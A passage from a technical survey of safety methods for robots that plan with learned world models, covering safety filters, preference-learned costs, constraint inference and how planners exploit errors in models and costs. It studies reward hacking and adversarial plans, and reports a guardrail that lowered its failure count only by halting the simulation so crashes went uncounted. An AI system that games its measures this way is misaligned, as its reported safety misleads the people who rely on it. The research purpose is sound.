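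Nakamura and colleagues compared these approaches on the red-block task, with 50 runs each. The policy was trained with a penalty for toppling blocks. One filter used a critic from the constrained-MDP literature to estimate the discounted risk of a future violation, and overrode actions whose risk was above a threshold. The other filter used the safety value function, with the same world model and classifier.

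| Method | Lifted safely | Toppled a red block | Not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Safety value function | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The value function toppled blocks in only one run fewer than the stricter risk critic. Its real advantage was that the robot still completed the task. A risk threshold between 0.05 and 0.1 might have narrowed this gap, and a robot that topples something in one run out of five is still not very safe.

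### Gentler corrections

Classifiers trained on yes-or-no labels tend to jump from one extreme to the other at the edge of the failure set. The value function then rates nearly all actions as equally safe until the last moment, when the filter abruptly takes over. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) used the same labels but penalised steep changes in the output between safe and failed examples. In a simulated driving task, this cut the largest single-step change from 1.2 to 0.17, with no loss of accuracy.

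A smoother value function allows gentler corrections. The new filter samples many actions, keeps those with at least a set fraction of the fallback action's safety value, and picks the one closest to the proposed action instead of switching to the fallback policy. The team trained the value function on data from both the task policy and the fallback policy so that it could estimate safety for ordinary actions as well as cautious ones.

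They tested the filters in 60 runs of a Skittles task. Without a filter, the robot spilled in 62% of runs and lifted the bag safely in 38%. The switching filter prevented every spill but left the bag on the table in 62% of runs, so the success rate stayed at 38%. The new filter also prevented every spill and raised the success rate to 80%. Without the penalty on steep changes, the success rate was again 38%, so gentler corrections helped only when the classifier was smooth.

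### AnySafe: a rule given as an image

Each of these filters enforces a single rule fixed during training. A robot that sweeps chocolates across a table might have to keep them out of the left corner today and the right corner tomorrow, and each rule would need its own classifier and value function. *AnySafe* avoids this by taking an image of a forbidden situation from the user at run time and forbidding every state similar enough to it.

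The first step is to measure similarity. Raw latent states are a poor basis for this because they also reflect details that have nothing to do with the rule. The AnySafe team therefore trained a projector, a two-layer network that turns a latent state $z$ into a shorter list of numbers $\tilde z$. For each pair of training images, they calculated a target similarity $s$ from the known positions of the objects, then minimised

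$$\big(\cos(\tilde z_1, \tilde z_2) - s\big)^2.$$

If $z_c$ is the latent state of the user's image, the safety margin and the failure set are

$$\ell(z; z_c) = -\cos(\tilde z, \tilde z_c), \qquad \mathcal{F} = \{z : \ell(z; z_c) \le \delta\}.$$

With a threshold of $\delta = -0.7$, for example, any state with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the forbidden image counts as a failure.

The next step is to train a value function $V(z; z_c)$ that takes the forbidden image as an extra input. Training repeatedly picks a random image from the world model's data, treats it as the forbidden outcome and updates the value function with the discounted safety Bellman equation. Most of these images show nothing dangerous, but training on them lets the filter steer away from almost any situation in the data. At run time, the filter encodes the user's image and overrides an action if the predicted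 next state has a value of $\delta$ or less.

An engineer can make the forbidden region larger or smaller by changing the threshold, without retraining anything. Subtracting $\delta$ from every margin also lowers the exact value function by $\delta$, because a minimum or maximum shifts by $\delta$ when all its inputs do.

### Choosing the threshold with conformal calibration

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from held-out examples so that the error rate stays below a chosen level $\alpha$. In *AnySafe*, the examples are pairs of images that a user would treat as the same failure, called positive pairs. Each pair gets a score of $-\cos(\tilde z_1, \tilde z_2)$, so the most similar pairs have the lowest scores. With $N$ positive pairs, the threshold is the score at position

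$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(N+1) \rceil$$

when they are sorted from smallest to largest.

Suppose there are 99 positive pairs and the engineer will accept a 10% error rate. Then $k = \lceil 0.9 \times 100 \rceil = 90$, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is −0.62, any state with a similarity of at least 0.62 to the forbidden image counts as a failure.

This works if the new pair is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 scores is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the chance that it is no higher than the 90th smallest old score is at least 90%. For a 1% error rate, the threshold would be the largest of the 99 old scores. That is the lowest error rate 99 pairs can guarantee, so the engineer would need at least 199 pairs for a rate of 0.5%.

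The guarantee holds even with a bad projector, which just spreads out the scores, loosening the threshold and causing more false alarms. But the error rate is an average over possible calibration sets and new pairs, so the rate for a particular calibration set can be higher. Exchangeability may also fail when a planner chooses the actions, because the planner searches for unusual, low-cost plans instead of drawing situations at random.

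More importantly for AnySafe, the guarantee covers the similarity measure, not the learned value function. It limits how often the system fails to recognise a forbidden situation that is already present. The filter compares the threshold with the value function, which also has to predict whether failure is inevitable, and AnySafe simply assumes the errors in this step are small. Calibrating the value function directly would require labels for states from which failure is inevitable, which are much harder to get than labels for visible failures.

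### AnySafe in simulation and on a real arm

The team first tested AnySafe on a simulated car that moves at a constant speed and can only steer. They counted two images as similar if the car's positions in them were within half a metre, and set the threshold for an error rate of 0.5%. They then compared the value function with a near-exact solution for 50 forbidden images. The last column shows how often the fallback policy avoided the forbidden region from 250 starting states where avoiding it was possible.

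| Filter | Unsafe states missed | Safe states recognised | Fallback policy stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rule, true car position | 3.0% | 98.2% | 96.0% |
| Any rule, true car position | 5.0% | 97.7% | 98.8% |
| Single rule, images | 4.1% | 97.1% | 90.8% |
| AnySafe without the projector | 48.0% | 99.1% | 83.6% |
| AnySafe | 8.2% | 96.6% | 92.4% |

AnySafe describes its performance as comparable to that of a filter trained for a single rule. That is fair for the fallback policy, but AnySafe missed twice as many unsafe states as the single-rule filter that used images. Its test was also harder, because the single-rule filters only had to handle a region in the centre. The 8.2% is far above the 0.5% error rate used for calibration. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which covers only similarity, because unsafe states also include those from which failure is inevitable. But it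 does mean the guarantee is weak evidence of how well the whole filter works.

Training on arbitrary images was important. The value function missed 22.1% of unsafe states when the team trained it on only nine typical situations and matched each new image to the nearest one. Changing the threshold also gave some control over how far away the car stayed. With thresholds calibrated for radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres, including a small extra margin that the team added to the threshold.

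The second test used a real Franka robot arm that swept chocolates across a table with a brush. The team recorded 30 movements that pushed the chocolates towards a forbidden region, each with a different image of that region, and replayed them with the AnySafe filter on. The chocolates came closer than the permitted distance less than 2% of the time. Three single-rule filters, each trained for one region, did worse when the team assigned each new image to the nearest of the three. When the forbidden region lay between two of the trained ones, AnySafe detected it but none of the single-rule filters did. For the regions they were trained on, the single-rule filters gave similar values to AnySafe.

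These experiments show that one filter can enforce many rules about position, but not that it can enforce rules like "do not spill". The projector learned from target similarities based on the positions of the car or the chocolates, and it isn't obvious how to measure the similarity of two spills. Tabbara and colleagues also point out that failures such as spilling a liquid or destabilising a stack don't naturally reduce to a fixed distance. Specifying a rule with an image is also ambiguous. If the image shows chocolates in a corner, the rule could forbid only chocolates there or any object, and the projector's training data determines which.

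### How many safe actions a filter refuses

A filter could avoid every failure by refusing every action, so its error rate means little without its false-alarm rate. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured both in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. A planner using the cross-entropy method steered a ball to a goal in a simulated maze, where a block appeared in a random place. If the filter refused an action, the ball braked.

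Because the fallback was just a brake, the team could check in simulation whether braking after each action would still prevent a collision. They could therefore calibrate the filter's decision itself, which AnySafe doesn't do. They set each filter to accept about 2% of hazardous actions and compared three ways of using the safety labels. The first trained a classifier on the latent state of an unchanged world model, the second added the labels to the world model's training, and the third trained a separate encoder on the labels alone.

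| Filter | Safe actions refused | Hazards due to the block accepted | Goals reached | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72% | 48% |
| Classifier on the world model | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% | 4% |
| Labels in the world model's training | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate encoder | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% | 7% |

The filter with the separate encoder rejected about half as many safe actions as the other two, and the ball reached as many goals as it did with no filter. This filter also had the most collisions of the three, partly because the others often stopped the ball. The planner's search did not account for the filter, so after a rejection the planner could propose nearly the same action again.

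The first filter accepted 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block, even though it met the 2% target overall. The target is an average over all hazards, so a low error rate near the walls can offset a high one near the block. Engineers who care about a particular hazard, such as hitting a person, should therefore calibrate for it separately. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions and leave extending the guarantee to the actions a planner proposes for future work.

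### Recovery for language-model agents

Guardrails for language models usually classify an output and block it if it seems unsafe. Blocking doesn't help if the model is steering a car towards an obstacle, since doing nothing also causes a crash. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the safety Bellman equation to train a guardrail that can also take over and recover. The system, ReGuard, is a small language model that reads a description of the situation, estimates the safety value of each possible action and supplies a safer action when needed. It learns from simulated outcomes instead of judgements about text. For a shopping assistant, for instance, the safety margin is the user's budget minus the total in the cart.

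In a simulated driving task described in text, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs when it chose every action. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did so in 39.5%, though newer models might do better. In the shopping task, ReGuard kept 7 of 8 carts under budget, the same as GPT-4o with no special training.

Pandya's team also tested a guardrail that predicted whether the next action would cause a collision and, if so, stopped the simulation. This guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping the simulation prevented the crash from counting. It didn't raise the success rate. Adding a recovery policy helped little, because the warnings came too late for the car to recover.

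ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover, flagging only 56% of the actions after which its fallback policy failed. It also needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, which many tasks for language-model agents lack. Each guardrail enforces only the rule it was trained on.

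## Learning costs from human comparisons

Many preferences are harder to define than a rule such as staying within a shopping budget. A passenger may dislike the way a car takes bends without being able to say what speed would be acceptable, and a yes-or-no label on each image wouldn't capture the complaint. However, the passenger can usually watch two clips and say which drive was better. Enough of these comparisons can train a reward model, a network that gives higher numbers to better behaviour. Reversing the sign of its output gives a cost.

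### From choices to a cost

A reward model gives a number to each state and action. Let $R_0$ and $R_1$ be the totals for two clips. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns them into a probability that the person prefers clip 0:

$$p = \frac{e^{R_0}}{e^{R_0}+e^{R_1}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_0-R_1)}}.$$

Equal totals give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The label $\mu$ is 1 if the person chose clip 0, 0 if they chose clip 1, and 0.5 if they had no preference. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss over all pairs:

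$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \big[\mu \log p + (1-\mu)\log(1-p)\big].$$

Training on human comparisons raises the reward for whatever is common in preferred clips and lowers it for whatever is common in rejected ones, so nobody has to explain what was wrong with a clip. However, as with VLWM's critic, the learned reward can rank plans but can't show whether the best one is acceptable.

### DROPJ

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) describe a complete system of this kind, called DROPJ, in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. They tested it on the video game Car Racing, which stood in for the real world. The game is seen from above, and the car should cover as much new track as possible without driving onto the grass.

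1. The researchers played 600 episodes, mostly safely but with some deliberate mistakes, and trained a world model on the recordings. It compresses each image into 32 numbers and predicts how they change.
2. A person then drove inside the world model with the arrow keys, while a decoder turned the predicted latent states back into pictures. Ten drives of about 30 seconds were enough. The driver also left the road on purpose, which does no harm in a simulation.
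3. The system cut these drives into clips of 20 steps and showed random pairs. The person judged whether each clip was safe and, if both were, which was better.
4. A reward model trained on the answers then guided a planner in the actual game. Using MPC, the planner compared 15 action sequences of 15 steps each and replanned after every four actions.

### How the labels weight safety

DROPJ's labels depend on both the direction of a preference and the reason for it. The table shows the cases in which clip 0 is at least as good as clip 1. If clip 1 is better, the labels are 0 and 0.25 instead of 1 and 0.75.

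| Answers | Label $\mu$ | Reward gap that fits the label |
|---|---|---|
| Only clip 0 is safe | 1 | No finite gap |
| Both safe, clip 0 is better | 0.75 | ln 3, about 1.1 |
| Both safe, no preference | 0.5 | 0 |
| Neither is safe | 0.5 | 0 |

The last column follows from the loss. If $\Delta = R_0 - R_1$, the slope of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $p - \mu$, so the gap stops changing when $p = \mu$, which means

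$$\Delta = \ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

For an ordinary preference with a label of 0.75, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two costs is ln 3, and training shrinks any larger gap. With a label of 1, widening the gap always lowers the loss. In practice, the gap stops growing when training ends or when widening it would worsen the fit to other pairs.

Kazantzidis and colleagues present a proof that reward models trained this way "prioritise safe behaviour", but it shows only that training pushes harder on safety labels than on ordinary ones. When the model is undecided, at $p = 0.5$, the slope is 0.5 for a safety label and 0.25 for an ordinary one. This doesn't guarantee that every safe plan will get a higher total than every unsafe one.

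The last row of the table shows another weakness. A pair made up of a clip with one wheel on the kerb and a clip far out on the grass gets a label of 0.5, so training pushes their total costs closer together. If every candidate plan leaves the road, the planner may have little basis for choosing the least bad one.

### User experiments on Car Racing

One person gave most of the feedback, and a second relabelled the pairs as a check. Each trained model then drove ten trials of 1,000 steps. The comparison included ReQueST, an older method that generates its clips by optimisation, and versions of DROPJ with parts removed. "Step labels" means marking single steps as good, unsafe or neutral.

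| Method | Clips from | Feedback | Seconds per query | Queries for best model | Minutes of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | Optimisation | Step labels | 1.7 | 3,675 | 102 |
| DROS | Human driving | Step labels | 1.7 | 2,205 | 61 |
| DROP | Human driving | Preferences | 7.1 | 500 | 59 |
| DROPe | Human driving | Preferences, ties allowed | 7.4 | 500 | 62 |
| DROPJ | Human driving | Preferences and safety questions | 7.9 | 500 | 66 |

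For the same feedback time, preferences led to higher scores than step labels. Preferences alone didn't clearly reduce driving on grass. Adding the safety questions did, and took less than a second more per query. DROPJ spent significantly less time on the grass than DROP or DROPe because it slowed down for bends, but it also scored significantly lower than DROPe.

With the second person's answers, DROPJ never left the road in its ten trials and scored 2,086 on average. A conventional reinforcement-learning agent scored about 2,800, but it had access to the game's true rewards and spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass while learning. DROPJ's reward model learned entirely inside the world model. But the recordings contained deliberate mistakes, which someone using a real car would have to stage safely, for instance against foam barriers.

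The researchers also corrupted some of the answers. When they randomised 60% of the answers about pairs in which both cars stayed on the road, DROPJ still spent close to the minimum time on the grass, while DROP and DROPe got much worse. Such errors can only move DROPJ's labels between 0.25 and 0.75. Errors in the answers about safety did far more damage, and DROPJ failed when more than 15% of those answers were wrong.

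### Trade-offs between kinds of safety

Obstacle Car Racing adds potholes, which slow the car down, and other cars. For each pair of clips, the person now names the most serious problem and picks the better clip, and each kind of problem has its own label weight. With both kinds of obstacle, labeling took 1,500 queries at about 9 seconds each, and training the world model took 42 hours instead of 10 on one graphics processor.

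| Ordinary weight | Grass weight | Pothole weight | Car weight | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.95 | No cars | Almost never left the road, hit more potholes |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 1 | No cars | Hit almost no potholes, drove on grass more |
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | Almost no grass, more potholes and collisions |
| 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | Very few potholes, no collisions, more grass |
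| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | Almost no grass, more collisions, slightly more potholes |

The small change in the label from 1 to 0.98 probably matters because the formula for the gap gives ln 49, about 3.9, for a label of 0.98 but no finite value for a label of 1.

In the last row, lowering the weight on collisions also made the agent's car hit more potholes, because other cars knocked it into them. The ordinary preferences also contained safety information, because the labeller had marked down clips in which the car was heading for an obstacle but hadn't yet reached it. With both obstacles present, lowering the weight on ordinary preferences to 0.75 reduced collisions but increased driving on grass and over potholes.

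### Queries generated by optimisation

In DROPJ, the clips can only show situations that the human driver thought to create. ReQueST searches for situations that would be useful to label. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, trained several reward models on the same labels, then looked for trajectories on which the models disagreed, trajectories with very high or very low predicted reward, and trajectories unlike any labelled so far. High-reward trajectories are useful because they can expose errors in the reward model before a planner exploits them. For each of these aims, the search maximises

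$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $J$ measures how well trajectory $\tau$ serves the aim, $p(\tau)$ is its probability under the world model, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic it must be.

In a simple navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a map and started its test in the opposite corner, near a trap. Methods that queried only places the agent had visited never learned about the trap, and their agents failed in 75% of tests. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. But a program supplied the labels, and the result depended on setting $\lambda$ to zero, which let queries show positions the agent could not reach from its training corner. In Car Racing, realistic trajectories worked best.

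Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Their agent had to collect apples in a 3D game without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the game to supply data for the world model, and another 10 hours drawing curves that rated how well each moment of a clip was going. The agent collected two of the three apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training than conventional reinforcement learning. Nearly all of these events were the contractors' mistakes, and removing the recordings that contained them made no significant difference to the final agent's safety. Because the curves rewarded being close to an apple, the best strategy would have been to stand next to one forever, so the team had to add a hand-written bonus for eating it.

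Kazantzidis and colleagues found that ReQueST took over three minutes to compute each 50-step clip on Car Racing. Users would therefore wait four hours for the 75 clips used for its best model, whereas DROPJ required five minutes of driving. When both methods used step labels, DROPJ's human-driven clips led to higher scores, though the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.06). They made no difference to time spent on the grass.

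The human-driven clips were also more varied, but ReQueST covered a few situations that they missed. The DROPJ team suggests that these situations were probably rare and didn't need priority. That seems wrong for safety, because accidents are rare too. Their other suggestion, to add a few rounds of optimised queries after the human-driven ones, looks better.

### Inferring rules from demonstrations

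People also reveal preferences through what they avoid. If someone carrying a cup always walks round the laptop, although the straight route is shorter, there is probably a rule against it. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) used this idea to recover an unsafe region from safe behaviour. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a common version that alternates between two steps. The algorithm trains a policy to maximise reward under the current guess at the constraint, then changes the constraint to penalise states that this policy visits and the expert doesn't.

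Methods that learn safety constraints often need risky exploration or recordings of violations. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, instead use rollouts in a learned model. Their method starts from a demonstrated state, randomly changes the expert's actions and predicts the result. If the changed actions earn more reward than the original ones, including an estimate of later reward, the method treats them as breaking a rule, because the expert would otherwise have chosen them. The paper proves that this inference is correct if the expert is optimal and the predictions and reward estimates are exact.

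In four simulated mazes, robots that planned with the learned constraints spent 4–9% of their time in forbidden areas, compared with 14–21% for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also trained on possibly unsafe behaviour. In five simulated robot tasks, violations fell by 35% to 97%. But the main method assumes that the reward is already known, which is a problem when people can't write down what they want. It would also infer a rule that doesn't exist if a person walked round a laptop only out of habit.

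Demonstrations have another limit, even when the expert is perfect. A driver who never hits a tree also never enters a state from which hitting one is inevitable, so the demonstrations cannot distinguish the failure set from this larger set. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that an idealised version of the method recovers the larger set. This could be useful, because Nakamura's team had to train a value function to find that set. However, the larger set depends on the expert's vehicle, so a constraint learned from a small car with good brakes could let a loaded lorry get too close to the trees.

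### Rare hazards and severe ones

If a hazard never appeared in any clip, the human comparisons don't constrain the reward the model gives it. Reddy and colleagues illustrate this with a train that can continue along its track or switch to another. Suppose in every labelled case either one track is empty or the current track has fewer people than the other. The rules "harm as few people as possible" and "never divert the train towards anyone" then lead to the same choices. Only a case with more people on the current track and at least one person on the other can distinguish the two rules.

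An optimised query might find that case, but only if the world model can generate it. The predicted images also have to be clear enough for a person to judge. Both of DROPJ's labellers skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, partly because of errors in these images.

Comparisons also give little information about how bad a hazard is. Someone who always prefers a dry table gives the same answer whether the alternative is a few drops of water or a ruined server. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) shows how this can undermine a cost budget. One collision often leads to others, so a few runs have very high costs. A standard Bradley-Terry model can rank runs correctly and still underestimate these extreme costs, which makes the average cost look too low.

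On three simulated navigation tasks with true cost limits of 20, 35 and 40, policies trained with a standard Bradley-Terry cost exceeded all three limits, with true costs of 27.0, 41.9 and 50.8. The proposed fix uses a safe-or-unsafe label for each run and pushes the learned cost of unsafe runs above the limit by more than a margin $\delta$. This reduced the true costs to 18.5, 34.9 and 37.5, below the limits. But someone has to choose $\delta$, and raising it from 1 to 2 made the policies too cautious. The method also assumes that people's answers contain no errors.

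### Disagreement between people

DROPJ's two labellers rarely disagreed about safety. Among the pairs of clips that both answered, they disagreed on about 2% of pairs with an unsafe clip and 23% of the other pairs. But the second labeller treated driving close to the edge of the road as mostly safe, and the car trained on that labeller's answers drove closer to the edge.

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, consider larger groups whose members have different goals but share a safety rule. Each simulated person has personal rewards $r_{\text{user}}$ and subtracts a penalty $K$ for every unsafe step. If

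$$K > 2L \max |r_{\text{user}}|,$$

where $L$ is the length of the trajectory, everyone prefers any safe trajectory to any unsafe one. For 20 steps and personal rewards between −1 and 1, $K$ must be above 40. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model trained on unlimited comparisons will then also rank safe trajectories above unsafe ones.

However, that model also learns the majority's goals. In tests where one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, Lin and Brown added the learned reward to the reward for a new task. The agent was often unsafe when the learned reward had a low weight, and when the weight was high, it was safe but did well only on tasks that matched the majority's goals.

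Learning a range of behaviours from the crowd and then training a second policy to choose among them for the new task gave better results. In the main tests, with balanced data, this approach reduced safety costs by 97–98% compared with ignoring safety, and earned 92–93% of the reward of a method that was given the safety rule. Unbalanced data made little difference.

Learning costs from human comparisons assumes that people agree on which steps are unsafe. If half the labellers object to driving near the kerb and half don't, collecting more data won't show who is right. A single reward model trained on their answers will reflect a compromise that depends on who supplied the most answers.

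### Whether safety should be tradeable

Even when everyone agrees on the comparisons, a reward model like DROPJ's allows the same trade-offs as a weighted sum. Suppose it learns to score a safe clip 5 points higher than one that touches the grass, and to add 1.1 points for each ordinary advantage. Five ordinary advantages then add 5.5 points, enough to outweigh one trip onto the grass. DROPJ's short plans limit how much progress can build up, but a planner with longer rollouts could make this trade more easily.

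Some preferences should be traded off against other goals. A passenger who dislikes hard braking would probably accept a little of it to arrive on time, and comparisons are a good way to find out how much. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) deliberately balance caution against high-reward behaviour that may include unsafe steps. This could be reasonable if the unsafe step is brushing a kerb, but not if it is hitting a pedestrian.

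Li, Ruan and Geng keep the learned safety cost separate from the reward and tune a Lagrange multiplier to hold the cost under a limit, though this still controls only the average cost. DROPJ's questions could support a stricter method, which the DROPJ paper doesn't test. The answers about whether each clip is safe could train a failure classifier like the one for the Skittles task, and the planner could treat the classifier's output as a hard constraint. The preferences between safe clips would then only rank the remaining plans. Since each answer covers a whole clip, training would also have to identify which of the clip's 20 steps were unsafe.

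## How planners exploit errors in the model and the cost

Some safety costs will be wrong, whether they come from a formula, a classifier or human comparisons. In the cup example with a penalty weight of 4, Route A costs 6 and Route B costs 5, so the robot goes round the laptop. If the safety model scores Route A at 0.5 instead of 1, Route A costs 2 + 4 × 0.5 = 4, and the robot carries the water over the laptop again. If the model scored Route A at 1.5, the robot would still choose Route B.

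A planner picks the plan with the lowest estimated cost, so the dangerous errors are those that make a bad plan's estimated cost too low. Model exploitation occurs when the planner selects a plan that scores well only because of an error in the model or the cost.

### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

Suppose a safety model recognises 999 of every 1,000 plans that pass over the laptop and gives the other one a safety cost of zero. Its average error is tiny, but the released planner for DINO-WM scores 9,000 rollouts to produce one plan. If all of them passed over the laptop and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one miss would be $1 - 0.999^{9000}$, or more than 99.9%. The missed plan would have a total cost of 2, the lowest of all, and the cross-entropy method would draw its next batch from around it. Real errors aren't independent, because similar plans get similar predictions.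 Some scenes may therefore have no missed plans, but where there is one, the search will probably find many more near it.

An average also mixes errors that affect the choice of plan with errors that don't. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, ran many action sequences from the same simulated starting state. Let $e_j$ be the error for plan $j$, meaning its predicted final latent state minus the encoded real one, and let $\bar e$ be the average of these errors over all $K$ plans. The mean squared error then splits exactly in two:

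$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \|e_j\|^2 = \|\bar e\|^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \|e_j - \bar e\|^2.$$

A model's prediction error can be split into the error that all plans share and the error in the differences between plans. If a model predicts a kitchen that is slightly too dark whatever the robot does, the shared error is large but the ranking of plans may hardly change. Across four kinds of world model and four tasks, the shared error was larger in 14 of 16 combinations. In six of those 14, correcting only the differences improved the ranking more than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error. In a separate study of another model, LeWorldModel, correcting the shared error worked better on two tasks, so neither error always matters more.

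Min's team also ranked 300 LeWorldModel plans in two ways, by the cost of their predicted outcomes and by the cost of their real outcomes once encoded. The 30 best plans in each ranking had between 2.6 and 4.1 plans in common on average, depending on the task, while choosing at random would give 3. All 300 plans came from a search with the same model, so they were probably much alike, and small errors could decide their ranking.

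### Why some exploitation is unavoidable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives the problem an exact definition. Let $J_{\mathcal T}(\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ if the world follows the transition model $\mathcal T$, which gives the probability of each next state. The true model $\mathcal T$ and a learned model $\mathcal T'$ are exploitable if there are two policies for which

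$$J_{\mathcal T}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal T}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi).$$

The policy $\pi$ is better in reality, but the learned model ranks $\pi'$ higher. Only the order matters, so a model that halved the value of every policy would be harmless.

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open subset, roughly a policy together with all small changes to its action probabilities. On such a set, two models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof compares the direction in which a small change improves a policy most under each model. If those directions differ anywhere, some small change improves the policy under one model and worsens it under the other, so the policies before and after the change form an inverted pair. If the directions agree everywhere,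 the models rank all policies the same way, which is very unlikely for a learned model.

Looking only at good policies doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem also holds for the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best one. The theorem doesn't cover a finite list of policies. Models that rank such a list safely can exist, but the paper finds no simple condition that guarantees one.

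The theorem shows that an inverted pair exists. It doesn't show that a planner will find the pair, or that the mistake would be large. The paper therefore also defines $\varepsilon$-exploitation, where both differences in value must exceed $\varepsilon$. For rewards between 0 and 1, it proves that no such pair exists if

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \le H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

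The left side is the effective planning horizon, the number of steps over which rewards carry much weight. The error $\delta$ is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the two models assign to the same set of next states. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it about tenfold, to 101 steps, requires a model a hundred times more accurate, with $\delta = 0.0001$.

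This bound would be hard to apply to a robot with a camera, because it assumes finite numbers of states and actions, and testing on held-out recordings can't establish a worst-case error. A model that is wrong only about what happens after someone yanks a bag of sweets could still have a $\delta$ close to 1, which would cut the safe horizon to about $1 + \varepsilon$ steps. A rule against spilling is meant for cases like this, so the short horizon may be justified even though it seems harsh.

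The same theory covers errors in the cost. The equivalent theorem, already known as reward hacking, holds when the world model is correct but the reward is wrong. Because the reward can be any function of state and action, both theorems apply to a safety cost summed over time. They don't directly cover the minimum margin over time that safety filters use.

### When latent distance misleads the planner

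The most common cost in these planners is the latent distance to a goal image, which can be badly wrong even when the predictions are good. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, studied a reproduction of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, a simulated task in which an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. The planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away, but only 26% of goals 100 steps away.

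Poor prediction doesn't explain the drop. Even 75 steps ahead, the predicted state had only 19% of the error that would come from assuming nothing moves, and the planner never looked more than 25 steps ahead. The latent distance was the problem. Its correlation with true distance was only 0.426, and at long range it fell as the true distance grew:

| True distance between two positions | Average latent distance |
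|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

When an agent is more than about 120 units from the goal, it can lower its cost by moving further away. In 26 of the 37 failures on distant goals, the agent finished further from the goal than it started.

A linear formula could recover the agent's position from the latent state almost perfectly, so Singh kept the world model and replaced only the cost. One replacement measured the distance between positions decoded with the linear formula. The other was a small network that learned to predict how many frames apart two recorded images were. The table gives success on the distant goals for both the reproduction and the original released LeWorldModel weights.

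| Cost | Reproduction | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 88% | 70% |
| Learned number of steps | 98% | 34% |

In the reproduction, the learned cost tracked straight-line distance less closely than the decoded positions did, but planning with it worked better. The learned cost reflected how long the journey takes. Among pairs of positions equally far apart, it was 24% higher when the wall lay between them, while latent distance was 4% lower.

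On the released weights, the learned cost did much worse than the linear one. Singh attributes this to the network having learned from encodings of real images, whereas a planner scores predicted states. The network's error on these weights was 74% higher for predicted states than for real ones, compared with 3% on the reproduction. This mismatch is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the 34% comes from a version that Singh had already retrained on both kinds of state, which cut the gap to 11%. The retraining used predictions for recorded actions, but a planner also tries many unrecorded ones, so exploitation of the learned cost may explain some of the remaining shortfall.

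The study covers one simple environment, with one training run for each of four models. Singh also reports that models with less accurate predictions planned more successfully, but the figures only partly support this. Models with prediction errors of 0.116, 0.410 and 0.829 reached 26%, 14% and 80% of distant goals, respectively.

### Plans that work only in the model

If someone adjusts an image until a classifier is confident it shows a cat, the result may look nothing like a cat. Tian and colleagues argue that planning can go wrong in the same way. They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts it will reach the goal but the plan fails when the agent carries it out.

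To measure this, they executed the planner's current plan after every round of the search. With DINO-WM on Wall, another task with a door between two rooms, success rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout. The plan after 30 rounds failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

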